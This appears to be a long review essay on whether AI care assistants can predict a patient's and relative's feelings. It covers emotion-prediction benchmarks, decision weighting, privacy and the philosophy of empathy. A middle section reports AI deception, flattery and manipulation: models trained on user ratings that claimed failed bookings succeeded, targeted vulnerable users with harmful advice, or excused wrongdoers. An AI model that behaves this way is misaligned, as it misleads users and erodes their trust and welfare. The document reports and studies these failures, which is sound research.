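Other people's experience can also be a better guide than imagination. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a speed date with a particular man. Some saw a photograph and description of him. Others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, and their errors were about half as large. This is encouraging for a system without feelings, since it can use reports from other patients as easily as Lena can.

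### Predicting what observers say

Most tests of language models compare them with observers, because it is much easier to ask strangers about a story than to follow people through their lives. The study by Gandhi and colleagues, a careful early example, has 1,280 questions based on 20 background stories. In one, Amy is applying to college. She wants to attend either the local state college or a private one, she thinks either that she can influence the decision or that it is mostly luck, and one of the colleges accepts her. For each of the eight resulting versions, the researchers could leave out the emotion, the outcome, or either of two appraisals, and ask the reader to infer it. They then repeated the questions with a picture of the character's face. In all, 567 people took part, and about 20 answered each question.

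Three language models of the time did about as well as people, and sometimes better. Asked which of four emotions Amy or someone like her would feel, people chose the most popular answer 64% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it 62%. In the stories about safety, Claude was better than people at working out what had happened from how the character felt (89% against 76%), but worse at working out whether the character had felt safe (61% against 70%). The models generally did better when they reasoned step by step before answering.

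A high score on this measure means that a model's answers are conventional, so beating people is less impressive than it sounds. A program that always gave the most popular answer would score 100%, which a group of people who disagree with each other cannot do. As with the model of *Split or Steal*, nobody could check whether the conventional answer was true, because Amy does not exist.

Models predict averages particularly well. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate words and images that large groups of people had already rated. For words, its average ratings of happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 with people's. The correlation was 0.90 for valence and 0.79 for arousal. But when the model was run twenty times to simulate twenty participants, its ratings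 varied less than people's did. Averages also leave out how each person differs from others, which the assistant would need to know about Omar.

Models predict feelings less accurately when two people react to the same event in opposite ways, as Lena and Omar might if the call relieved her and embarrassed him. Bommana, Saim and Jiang (2026) collected 1,000 one-sentence scenes of this kind in *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*. In one, a door jams. The daughter inside the bedroom is relieved it will stay shut, while her mother in the hallway is afraid somebody is breaking in. The scenes never name the emotions. For each person, the model chooses from five emotions, all pleasant or all unpleasant, so the options already show whether that person feels good or bad.

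The best of seven models, GPT-5.5, had an average f-score of 67.3 out of 100, compared with 93.0 for the two people who labelled the scenes. This gap probably overstates the difference, because the same two people had decided the official answers together. The model recognised only 20% of the cases of joy and labelled most of the others as relief. It identified 95% of the cases of embarrassment, but it also often chose embarrassment where the annotators had chosen something else, such as anger. An assistant that made the same mistake might decide that Omar was embarrassed when he was furious with it, and leave him alone when it should apologise.

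### An expert answer key

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used experts' answers instead. Its test, FACET, has 480 items in both English and Chinese, and a team of psychologists and psychotherapists wrote or revised them. In the 60 items on predicting emotions, the model reads about a situation and chooses from a list of 62 emotions. In one item, 18-year-old Lucy comes home to find her brother's classmates laughing at a video of her, aged ten, performing as a princess in a bedsheet. The experts' answer is shame or embarrassment.

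GPT-5 gave exactly the experts' answer 55.0% of the time in English and 55.6% in Chinese. The other eight models scored between 32% and 57%. These figures are hard to compare with those for Amy. Someone guessing at random from 62 emotions would almost never be right, and 13 of the 60 items need more than one label. The scoring also treats a near miss as completely wrong, so a model that predicted "humiliated" for Lucy would be marked wrong even though its answer was essentially right. People often disagree about Amy with just four emotions to choose from, so they would probably miss many of these answers too.

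All nine models did worse when a speaker was hiding an emotion. In English, none got more than 38.33% of these items right. In one item, Mary has found out that her husband deletes his messages to a former girlfriend. He denies it, and she says, "Oh, I see", and asks whether she should leave the two of them to chat. The experts say she is dissatisfied or angry. The models often mistook restrained resistance for hurt. That mistake would matter with Omar, who might say "Do whatever you think best" to mean that the assistant should mind its own business.

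The English scores may be unfairly low. GPT-5 got 57.6% of the hidden emotions right in Chinese and only 31.9% in English, even though it is an American model. Lv and colleagues chose the list of emotions partly for its relevance to Chinese, and their experts worked in a Chinese setting. Some of the answers may be less obviously correct when the conversation is in English.

FACET also tested how well the models comfort people in conversation, and being good at naming emotions did not make a model good at this. GPT-5 came last of the nine in Chinese and second to last in English. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was one of the nine, but the researchers had chosen it after comparing several candidates with professional counsellors.

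Newer models have since replaced all nine, so these 2025 scores don't show what the best models can do now.

### How strong will the feeling be?

A model may predict the right emotion but the wrong strength. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how it would feel to win or lose between 20p and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). People give gains and losses about equal weight in this task, but eight of nine models gave gains more weight than losses of the same size. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at about +50 but large losses at only about −25.

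The ratings also depended on the format of the prompt. When a model rated each amount in a separate prompt, small amounts often got nearly the same rating as large ones. When two of the models rated all the amounts together, their ratings became almost proportional to the amounts, and the extra weight on gains disappeared or reversed.

Marks and Vollberg asked the models about "their own" feelings, not a particular user's, so their results do not show how accurate a forecast for Omar would be. But the assistant would have to ask a model a similar question, and the answer could depend on whether it asked about the call and the private talk together or separately. That would be a serious problem for Jeremy's formula, but it would matter less if the assistant only had to say which option Omar would mind more.

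### Predicting what people say about themselves

El-Tawil and colleagues tested whether a system can learn about people's own feelings from observers' ratings. They trained models on podcast recordings, which observers had rated for valence and arousal, and then tested them on the monologues.

The models learned to match observers' ratings fairly well, but they matched the speakers' own reports much less closely. For arousal, a model that used the sound of the voice scored 0.48 against the observers' ratings and only 0.03 against the speakers' reports. For valence, a model that used the transcript scored 0.64 against the observers and about 0.31 against the speakers. Most of the models scored between about 0.26 and 0.34 against the speakers' reports of valence, which is close to how well the human observers did. The models had evidently learned to reproduce the observers' judgments, including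 their errors.

A language model called gpt-oss-20B predicted speakers' feelings much more accurately for monologues whose content it rated as personally important to the speaker. For monologues that it rated 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, its predictions of valence agreed with the speakers' reports at 0.8, and the equivalent figure for the actors' recordings was 0.7. For monologues that it rated 1 or 2, agreement was close to zero. This suggests that Omar's feelings would be easier to predict, since his heart and his daughter's opinion of him presumably matter to him a great deal. However, because the model rated the monologues itself, it may partly have given high ratings to the ones it found easy to understand.

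These models also had an advantage that the assistant lacks, because the speakers were already talking when the models judged their feelings.

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models could predict each person's life satisfaction from facts such as income, health and employment, using survey data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models' predictions were wrong by between 1.57 and 1.80 points on average. A linear regression, a simple statistical method, was wrong by 1.37 points. The regression was fitted to other people's answers to the same survey, which presumably helped. But the worst model's extra error, 0.43 points, is about as large as the effect of losing a job or getting married on life satisfaction.

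The models made their largest errors with the least satisfied people, whom an assistant should worry about most. They gave too little weight to how free people felt to run their own lives, and three of the four gave too much weight to education. All four overestimated how much poor health and unemployment reduce satisfaction. Omar has a heart condition and wants to manage on his own, so a model that makes these errors might overestimate how unhappy his condition makes him and underestimate how unhappy he would be to lose control over who knows about it.

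Part of the reason may be that the models rely on how similar the descriptions of experiences are. To test this, the researchers showed them fake research papers in which one absurd experience, such as hearing unicorn voices, made people more satisfied and another, such as having a dinosaur companion, made them less so. They then asked about experiences whose descriptions fell between the two. Three of the four models gave predictions that shifted gradually from more satisfaction to less as the descriptions moved from the first experience to the second, though the papers hadn't covered these intermediate cases.

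Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of their life as a whole, and it may hardly change when a daughter gets a phone call. So this study is better evidence of what models associate with happiness in general than of how well they would predict Omar's reaction.

### Countries and cultures

In the same survey, after adjusting for individual circumstances, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that people in some countries were up to 2.1 points less satisfied than Americans, and in others up to 1.0 point more. The models were told which country each person lived in but mostly predicted differences of less than half a point. They failed to predict the unusually high satisfaction of people in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and predicted that people in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe would be only a little less satisfied than average. Errors also tended to be larger in poorer countries and in those where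 fewer people use the internet. This may be because people in those countries have written less of the text that models are trained on.

That explanation does not cover every mistake. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 598 European American and Latin American participants from an earlier study, who had rated how strongly they would express various emotions in everyday situations. Some of these emotions, such as friendliness and guilt, connect people to each other, while others, such as pride and anger, assert a person's independence. Latin Americans expressed the first kind more strongly than the second, and European Americans did the reverse.

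All six models predicted the Latin American pattern correctly but reversed the European American one. They portrayed European Americans as friendlier and less proud than European Americans say they are, even though many European Americans write in English online. This may be because companies have trained the models to be agreeable and the models therefore portray everyone else as agreeable too, but the study did not test this.

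The models' answers also varied far too little, while people's varied widely. The researchers asked each question 190 times and got nearly the same answer each time, and making the models choose their words more randomly hardly helped. Most of the models matched the human results better when asked about Latin Americans in English instead of Spanish, so asking in a group's own language does not guarantee that a model will understand that group's culture better.

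This study measured what people express, which may differ from what they feel. Omar might come from a family in which nobody shows anger to a guest. The assistant would need to know this to avoid mistaking his silence for a sign that he did not mind.

### The average patient and Omar

The test closest to the assistant's situation is *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used the diaries of 42 people who had recorded what they did, and often how they felt, for 28 to 44 days. Because people forget to write things down, the researchers had a language model invent about as many further events to fill the gaps, but the moods they tested came from the participants. For 123 events in the lives of 15 people, a model read the person's earlier diary and a factual description of the event, then predicted the mood the person had reported.

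GPT-5 was the best of ten models at judging from a written description whether the mood of an event was positive, negative or mixed. It judged 69.9% of the events correctly. But 78 of the 123 moods were positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would have scored 63.4%, only eight events fewer than GPT-5. GPT-5 did worse at naming the particular moods, with an f-score of 39.1%, and no model scored above 41.1% on that task even when it saw a photograph of the event.

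The ten models did not include the newest ones, but Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on a related task, predicting people's answers to 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences, each with four options. With no information about a person, the models were right 34.8% of the time on average, and the diary raised this to 47.2%. The highest score was 73.2%, by GPT-6 Astra when it was given the diary, a description of the person and a vague summary of their survey answers. With the diary alone, no model scored above 55.0%. Since feelings depend on what people want, a model that has to guess at someone's preferences will often have to guess at their feelings too.

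These results differ greatly from GPT-4o's correlations of about 0.9 with average ratings. Some of the difference comes from the scoring methods, and 15 people are too few to settle much. But the rest of the evidence also suggests that models are good at predicting how people in general react to familiar things, and much less reliable at predicting how one person will react to something new. A good language model could probably predict whether most patients would dislike having a machine report them to their children. Omar's assistant should be much less confident that Omar would dislike it, and even less confident about how many days he would mind. None of these tests covered how long a feeling would last.

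None of them compared two actions, either. A model that correctly predicts Omar's mood on a day when Lena rings may still be wrong about how the call affects it, because he might have been miserable anyway. To find out which choice upsets patients more on average, researchers could have assistants choose at random, for many consenting patients, whether to call a relative or talk to the patient first, and then ask everyone how they felt. To find out whether Omar reacts the same way, the assistant could record a prediction before each action, ask him about it afterwards, and track how often it was wrong.

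## How should predicted feelings count in a decision?

Even if the assistant could predict exactly how Omar and Lena would feel, it would still have to decide whose feelings to spare. Jeremy's formula treats a −2 for Omar as just as bad as a −2 for Lena.

### Comparing Omar's feelings with Lena's

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the economist Lionel Robbins argued that we can observe which of two things a person prefers, but we can't observe whether one person gets more satisfaction than another. In 1938 he retold a story about a Brahmin who heard an official explain Bentham's principles and objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he saw no scientific way to prove him wrong, and he thought counting people equally was a moral choice.

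The difficulty can change what the assistant does. Suppose Omar and Lena each score its two options from 0 (no harm) to −10.

| Action | Omar | Lena | Total | Total with Lena's scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell Lena now | −6 | −1 | −7 | −8 |
| Talk to Omar first | −2 | −4 | −6 | −10 |

Talking to Omar wins by one point. But perhaps Lena understates her feelings, and her −4 is as bad as a −8 from Omar. Doubling her scores to correct for this makes the call win, even though she would still prefer the same option and accept the same gambles. More generally, if one of Lena's points is worth k of Omar's, the call totals −6 − k and talking to Omar totals −2 − 4k, so the call wins whenever k is more than 4/3.

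Harsanyi answered this kind of scepticism in 1955. If two people behave alike in every way we can observe, he argued, we have no good reason to suppose that they differ in some hidden way. Where they behave differently, we can look for the cause and allow for it. If Omar lost a night's sleep over something he scored at −2, and Lena lost one over something she scored at −4, then one of her points is probably worth about half of one of his, and the assistant should talk to Omar first. A sceptic who still says that sleepless nights hurt Lena more would have much the same reason to doubt that she feels anything at all. Even Robbins accepted that people constantly compare satisfactions in daily life.

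*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, an essay about medication robots like the Andersons', defends putting numbers on values by pointing to doctors who ask patients to rate their pain from 1 to 10. Patients find the question confusing but usually give an answer like "between 4 and 6". A doctor can use such a rough answer to judge whether the pain is getting worse, but an assistant needs more precision if its decision depends on whether k is 1.2 or 1.4. The assistant could try every plausible value of k, perhaps from 0.5 to 2, and ignore the imprecision if the same action won each time. Here the winner changes with k, so a one-point lead is hardly a reason to choose either action.

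### Acting on an uncertain forecast

Expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, works well for small decisions that come up often. If the assistant chooses whether the dispenser chimes at eight or nine, it will sometimes annoy Omar, but its mistakes will be minor and it can learn from them. Choosing the option with the better average every day should leave him better off over a year.

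Averages are a worse guide to rare disasters. Suppose Omar will certainly lose 2 points under one option. Under another, he has a 95% chance of losing nothing and a 5% chance of losing 30 points because he would stop speaking to Lena. The risky option has the better expected value, −1.5. But at a 7% risk its expected value would be −2.1, and the assistant is unlikely to be able to tell 5% from 7%. When a harm would be hard to undo and its probability is a rough guess, the assistant should be more cautious than the average suggests. It could count very large losses double, or reject any option where the chance of such a loss exceeds a set limit. It must be equally cautious about Omar's heart, because a rule that guarded only against humiliation would keep the assistant quiet while he fell ill.

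The assistant can often ask the person how they would feel. Suppose Omar is equally likely to mind Lena knowing or to secretly like her attention. A call would make him feel 6 points worse if he minds and 2 points better if he likes the attention, while saying nothing would make him feel 1 point worse either way. The call has an expected value of −2, so an assistant that had to guess should say nothing. If it asks first and he answers honestly, it can choose the better action in each case, which raises the expected value to +0.5. Asking is therefore better than guessing if it causes less than 1.5 points of awkwardness.

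Asking people how they would feel makes sense when there is time, the answer could change the decision, and the question does no harm. The assistant can't ask Lena how she would feel about the missed tablets without revealing that they were missed. It could have asked both people months ago, when there was no secret to keep.

### A total, a reason or an alarm

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that decisions should eventually depend only on forecasts of happiness. It imagines a robot called HedonMed whose only duty is to produce enough expected happiness. Having a single duty has the great advantage of ruling out conflicts between duties. HedonMed gives weight to a patient's independence only because people are happier when they feel in control. Like Jeremy, it is impartial, and when it lacks time or information, it follows ordinary moral rules until it can finish its calculations.

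The essay calls an action good enough if it makes some people happier and nobody unhappier. Omar's assistant has no such action, so it would have to look for the one with the least bad total, and errors in its forecasts would then start to matter. Suppose it considers ten replies that would all leave Omar's mood unchanged, and its forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The reply with the best forecast will look about 1.5 points better than it is, on average, because the assistant has picked the reply it overestimated most. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The overestimate grows as the assistant considers more replies.

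HedonMed also has to give advice that its users find agreeable, because otherwise they will stop using it. The essay treats this requirement as a safeguard, but it also gives HedonMed a reason to tell doctors what they want to hear.

The Andersons' EthEl weighs several duties instead. In the essay's account, an early reminder to take her medicine scores 0 for avoiding harm, 0 for doing good and −1 for respecting the patient's autonomy, while leaving her alone scores 0, 0 and 2. After several hours without the medicine, a reminder scores 2, 2 and −1, and EthEl reminds her. A designer could add a fourth score for how the patient would feel. The best reason to do it this way is that a promise or a refusal still counts separately, however pleasant it would be to ignore it. The main weakness is that somebody has to choose the weights, and it is hard to justify equating a given amount of humiliation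 with a given risk to the heart. The scores may also overlap. If nagging embarrasses the patient, the designer could count her embarrassment twice, as a feeling and as a loss of autonomy.

Aliman and Kester (2022), in *Moral programming*, would include even more in the score. They object that utilitarian programs usually record only what happens to the person affected, at one moment. Their approach could also take account of who acts, what they do and who is judging, over a period of time. Omar's humiliation might then count for more if the assistant broke a promise than if the dispenser had a fault. They want society to choose the values and to be able to revise them easily, because any moral view may turn out to be wrong. But including the judge's point of view is risky. They mention that people consider crashes involving self-driving cars more severe than similar crashes involving human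 drivers, and a neighbour's disgust at foreign nurses could affect the score in the same way.

A forecast can also serve as an alarm. If the assistant predicts serious humiliation, it stops and asks Omar or a nurse, without weighing the humiliation against anything else. This requires much less accuracy than calculating a total, because the assistant only has to detect that something may be badly wrong.

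Alarms are often false when the danger is rare. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 actions would really humiliate Omar, and the assistant flags 80% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. It will raise 135 alarms, of which only 40 are right, and miss 10 humiliations. A nurse who gets that many false alarms may start to ignore them. The assistant could reserve alarms for forecasts of despair or a lasting breach with Lena, and treat ordinary embarrassment as one reason among several. Both uses seem safer than having the assistant try to make Omar as pleased as possible.

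### When pleasing people becomes the goal

An assistant that gets credit for Omar's good mood can earn it by solving his problems, but it is usually easier to tell him that he was right, let him believe something false, or ask how he feels just after a joke.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The usual tests looked good and most trial users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI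 released it anyway. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company has since promised to let such doubts from testers block a launch. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the incident doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user could not see. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user should travel at all. In another, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone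 else sensible advice. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, made a predicted feeling the reward itself. A language model played users with troubles such as academic stress, and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each reply. The reward for a conversation was

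r = final emotion score / 100

Training raised the model's score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the scores of much larger models, and the model kept most of its skill in mathematics and programming. This is the best evidence for maximising, but the same language model simulated the users in both training and the test, so the trained model may have learned to score well with that simulator rather than to comfort people.

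Worse, a model trained on RLVER's simulated users seems to learn to excuse people who behaved badly. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, noticed that 24.6% of these users are validation-seekers, who privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They trained models with 0% to 50% validation-seekers among the simulated users, then tested them on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged half of the posters to be at fault. The original model cleared 34% of these at-fault posters, and training without validation-seekers barely changed that figure. Each extra ten percentage points of validation-seekers raised it by three or four points.

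The models could still tell who was at fault. If H is the proportion of innocent posters whom a model clears, and F is the proportion of guilty ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. d′ measures how well the model separates the two groups, and c measures how strict its threshold is for clearing anyone. For the original model, H was 0.61 and F was 0.34, so d′ was about 0.69 and c about 0.07. Making half of the training users validation-seekers lowered c by about 0.46 and raised d′ slightly, so the model still separated the groups but cleared more people in both.

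Asking for honesty gave guilty posters no measurable protection. Training raised the proportion the model cleared by 11 percentage points among those who asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who didn't ask. Zhang's team tested mainly one small model with simulated users, so the size of the effect may differ with other models or real users.

Real people reward flattery too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When 800 people discussed a real quarrel with either a flattering model or a critical one, those who talked to the flattering model felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends, yet they trusted it more and were keener to use it again. If Omar complained about Lena, an assistant that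 took his side might get a good rating but keep him from reconciling with her, and Lena's feelings would not affect the rating.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in ordinary use of Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations could seriously distort a user's view of reality. But among conversations that users rated, those with at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up than the rest.

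Even a warmer tone may make a model less truthful. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models on replies rewritten to sound warmer. The models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when users said they were sad. Training two of the models on colder replies had little effect on their errors or reduced them.

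*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that empathy is to blame. One of its training methods uses the harmonic mean of three scores: how well the model understands the user's point of view, how warmly it writes, and whether it meets the user's unspoken need. A warm reply based on a misreading gets a low combined score, since 0.1, 1 and 1 have a harmonic mean of 0.25. But a false reply could still score well on all three, so the training needs some other reward for truth.

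Some people want validation. About 10% of the discussions in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) were positive about it, and some users valued the emotional support. If Omar is deeply ashamed, he may need reassurance before he can talk about the tablets. But he might give the same thumbs-up to an assistant that told him he didn't need the tablets.

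### Limits, hindsight and consent

One remedy is for the assistant to rule out lies and pressure, then choose whichever remaining action would feel best. That would stop it inventing phone calls from Lena. Williams and colleagues tried something similar, using another language model to remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the model being trained learned to talk users out of booking instead. Zhang and colleagues tried penalising endorsement, which worked in some training runs but not others.

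A limit can also miss its target. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes a penalty for replies whose emotional tone is too close to the user's:

penalty = 0.1 × max(0, similarity − 0.3)

A reply with a similarity of 0.8 would lose 0.05. This penalty might stop a model from matching Omar's rage, but it would also discourage the model from being sad with him after a funeral, and it would not apply to a calm lie. Limits are still worth having, because lying to Omar is wrong even if the assistant finds another way to manipulate him. They will probably hold better if the assistant is not also trying to maximize its score.

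Another remedy is to predict how Omar would feel if he knew everything, including what the assistant did and why. Like Harsanyi's informed preferences, this counts against the comforting lie, since Omar would be hurt to learn that Lena never rang. But nobody can observe a fully informed Omar, so the assistant would rarely find out that its prediction was wrong. Full information can also spoil innocent things such as a surprise party, since an Omar who knew everything could not be surprised. It seems better to ask whether he would object if he later learned how the assistant had influenced him, because he would probably forgive it for keeping a party secret but not for lying about Lena's call.

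What people say later can provide some evidence. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want companies to offer a version of their models trained for long-term results, such as less regret and more progress towards a person's goals. Sharma and colleagues found users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most of the users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude encouraged still held those beliefs and expressed no regret. A model trained only to reduce regret could therefore succeed by keeping people from learning that their beliefs are false.

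Omar could also agree in advance to how the assistant may affect his feelings. He might want bad news without softening, and allow a call to Lena only after three missed days. Anderson, Kumar and their co-authors suggest letting users choose whether a model carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them, and letting them overrule it. This suits both people who want comfort and people who want candour. However, asking for honesty hardly helped the posters in Zhang's experiment, so something other than the model's own training may have to enforce Omar's choice. Omar also can't consent for Lena. And an assistant trained to please might ask for his permission when he is tired and likely to say yes, so he should be able to withdraw it the next morning.

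### Feelings that Omar has told nobody about

The better the assistant predicts Omar's feelings, the more it usually has to know about him. To foresee his humiliation, it may need to remember his quarrels with Lena and how he sounds at night. From these it might work out that he is afraid of becoming a burden, a fear he has never told anyone about.

One could object that this is an intrusion even if the assistant is right, tells nobody and acts kindly, because it takes away Omar's usual choice of who learns about his fears. In the assistant's defense, people constantly guess at each other's feelings, and we call it tact when Lena does so before choosing her words. But Lena forgets most of her guesses, and no company can read them. A stored forecast that Omar is lonely and ashamed could reach an insurer or a swindler. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans most workplace and school systems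 that infer emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data, but the ban doesn't cover Omar's home.

Asking Omar how he would feel intrudes less than inferring it, because he can refuse to answer. When the assistant has to predict, it could use only the information needed for the decision, let Omar see and correct the forecast, and delete it afterwards. For Lena, who never agreed to have her feelings predicted, it might make a rougher forecast based on how most daughters would feel.

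If the assistant had less information about Omar, he would also be harder to manipulate. Williams and colleagues found that their model used information about users to pick out the few it could exploit. If the assistant works out that Omar agrees to almost anything when he is lonely, it could use his loneliness to judge both when he most needs company and when he is most likely to let it ring Lena.

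## What is missing if a system predicts suffering but does not feel it?

Suppose the assistant correctly predicts that a call to Lena will humiliate Omar, and calls her anyway. It may have decided that the risk to his heart mattered more than his humiliation. But it may also have failed to recognize his humiliation as a reason not to call, or recognized the reason and ignored it. Some people who say that a moral agent needs empathy mean that an agent without empathy would judge wrongly, while others mean that it would judge correctly but not care enough to act on its judgement. Either claim could be true even if a machine can predict feelings without having any.

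### Judging without empathy

The philosopher Jesse Prinz rejects both claims in a 2011 paper, which *Not By Empathy Alone* quotes at length. By empathy he means affective empathy, or feeling what one takes another person to be feeling. If a surgeon killed a healthy person and used the organs to save five dying patients, we would presumably feel more empathy in total for the five, but we would still judge the killing wrong. A robbery victim can judge that the thief wronged him without empathising with himself. People condemn tax evasion without picturing anyone it hurts, and they condemn desecrating a grave even if the dead person has no living relatives. Empathy can also fail to reveal a wrong. If Prinz eats the last cookie and you are delighted that he did, he may share your delight and still feel guilty for not offering it to you.

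These examples show that people can make some moral judgements without empathising at the time, but not that someone who had never empathised could learn to make them. Prinz finds no good evidence that children need empathy to learn moral judgement. He cites studies in which children could tell moral rules from conventions before their third birthday but made little use of empathy in their moral reasoning until high school. However, children may feel empathy for years before they mention it as a reason.

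Prinz thinks moral judgements contain emotions. On his view, judging that it is wrong to humiliate Omar involves being disposed to feel guilty about doing it, or angry with anyone who does. The assistant feels no guilt or anger, so if Prinz is right, it cannot make moral judgements and can only predict which ones people would make.

*Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?* (2019), a reply to Prinz, objects that his examples are easy cases in which everybody already knows the rule. In a dilemma, it matters how the people involved feel, and one has to take their perspective to find out. The reply mentions autistic people who want to help somebody but say they struggle to know how. It also imagines a robot that has learned some moral principles and can apply them, but to which they would be just more rules. A creature without empathy, it argues, would be clueless in a new situation. Even guilt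 seems to need empathy, since I have to put myself in someone's place to feel guilty about making them cry.

Most of this supports the need for cognitive empathy, which the assistant may have. Omar's case is a dilemma of this sort, and the assistant needs to know how he would feel, but finding that out is cognitive empathy. The reply rejects Prinz's definition, and accepts that most people would agree morality can do without empathy if empathy is only a matching feeling. So the two sides disagree less about judgement than they seem to.

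The psychologist Paul Bloom argues that empathy also distorts judgement. In *Empathy Is a Moral Force*, the psychologist Jamil Zaki retells one of Bloom's examples, the story of Baby Jessica, who was trapped in a well in front of television cameras. Donors gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to support her while ignoring countless other people suffering at the same time. Prinz describes an experiment in which people read about Sheri, a woman waiting for medical treatment. Most refused to move her ahead of patients in greater need, but most moved her up when the experimenters encouraged them to empathise with her. In mock trials, jurors recommended harsher sentences if the victim expressed sadness and lighter ones if the defendant did.

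An assistant with human empathy might therefore side with Lena because she cried. An assistant without that empathy could give Omar's silent shame the same weight as Lena's tears, provided it predicted both. But if it learned how much feelings matter from people who favour those who cry, it could still pick up their bias.

None of this shows that people could judge well without empathy, because a faculty can be biased and still be necessary, a point made in the 2019 reply. Zaki adds that the bias is not fixed. He thinks people who fail to empathise with outsiders often could but don't want to, and those who believe that empathy can grow are more willing to try. He still agrees with Bloom that utilitarian principles are a better guide for policy than empathy.

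### What moves people to help

Knowing that Omar will suffer does not by itself give anyone a motive to prevent it, but in people, empathic concern often does. Daniel Batson and colleagues (1981) had 44 women watch another student, Elaine, apparently receive electric shocks, then offered them the chance to take her place. Some of the women had read that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, which the researchers expected to increase their concern. Among those who could leave early instead of watching the rest, 91% of the women who thought Elaine was like them volunteered to take the shocks, compared with 18% of the others. Leaving would have been an easier way to stop feeling bad, which suggests that this was not the volunteers' only motive.

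The evidence that sharing a feeling leads people to help is weaker. Prinz cites a 1982 analysis of many studies, which found that children who were better at attributing emotions to other people tended to help more, but children who shared the emotions did not. A similar analysis from 1997 found only a weak link between empathy and helping, and only when helping required little of the helper. The result for children is encouraging for the assistant, because attributing emotions is roughly what it does, though the children who noticed that somebody was sad presumably also cared.

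Other emotions can move people to act too. In one experiment that Prinz describes, people who had given shocks to an innocent person then made more than three times as many fundraising calls for a charity as people who had given none. He also relies on a 1972 study in which 87.5% of people who found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger who had dropped some papers, compared with 4% of those who found nothing. That effect is suspiciously large for such a small sum, and James Weyant and Russell Clark could not reproduce it when they repeated the experiment a few years later.

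Prinz concludes that people can act morally without empathy, because guilt, anger and pride can motivate them instead. This is probably true, but those are feelings too. Everyone in these experiments had feelings, so the results don't show whether something other than feeling could motivate moral action. Zaki thinks that feelings make moral action more reliable, since people find it hard to stick to principles when they are hungry or distracted. That is a good reason for people to cultivate empathy, but it applies less to the assistant, which does not get hungry.

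### Do psychopaths understand what they ignore?

Psychopathy is the usual example of understanding other people's feelings without caring about them. Clinicians diagnose it from a checklist of traits, including a lack of empathy, shallow emotions and a varied criminal record. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair reported evidence that psychopaths also lack moral understanding, which he attributed to their lack of empathy. If he was right, the assistant might also fail to understand what is wrong with humiliating Omar.

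Blair used short stories about misbehaviour at school, which Dolan and Fullam (2010) reused in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*. In the four moral stories, a child hits another, knocks another over, takes another's bag or smashes the school piano. In the four conventional ones, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out of the classroom without permission or a child turns his back on the teacher. After each story, the experimenter asks whether the act is all right, how bad it is on a scale from 1 to 10, and why it is bad. The last and most important question is whether the act would be all right if the teacher said that anybody could do it. From about the age of three, children tend to think that a teacher can permit talking but not hitting.

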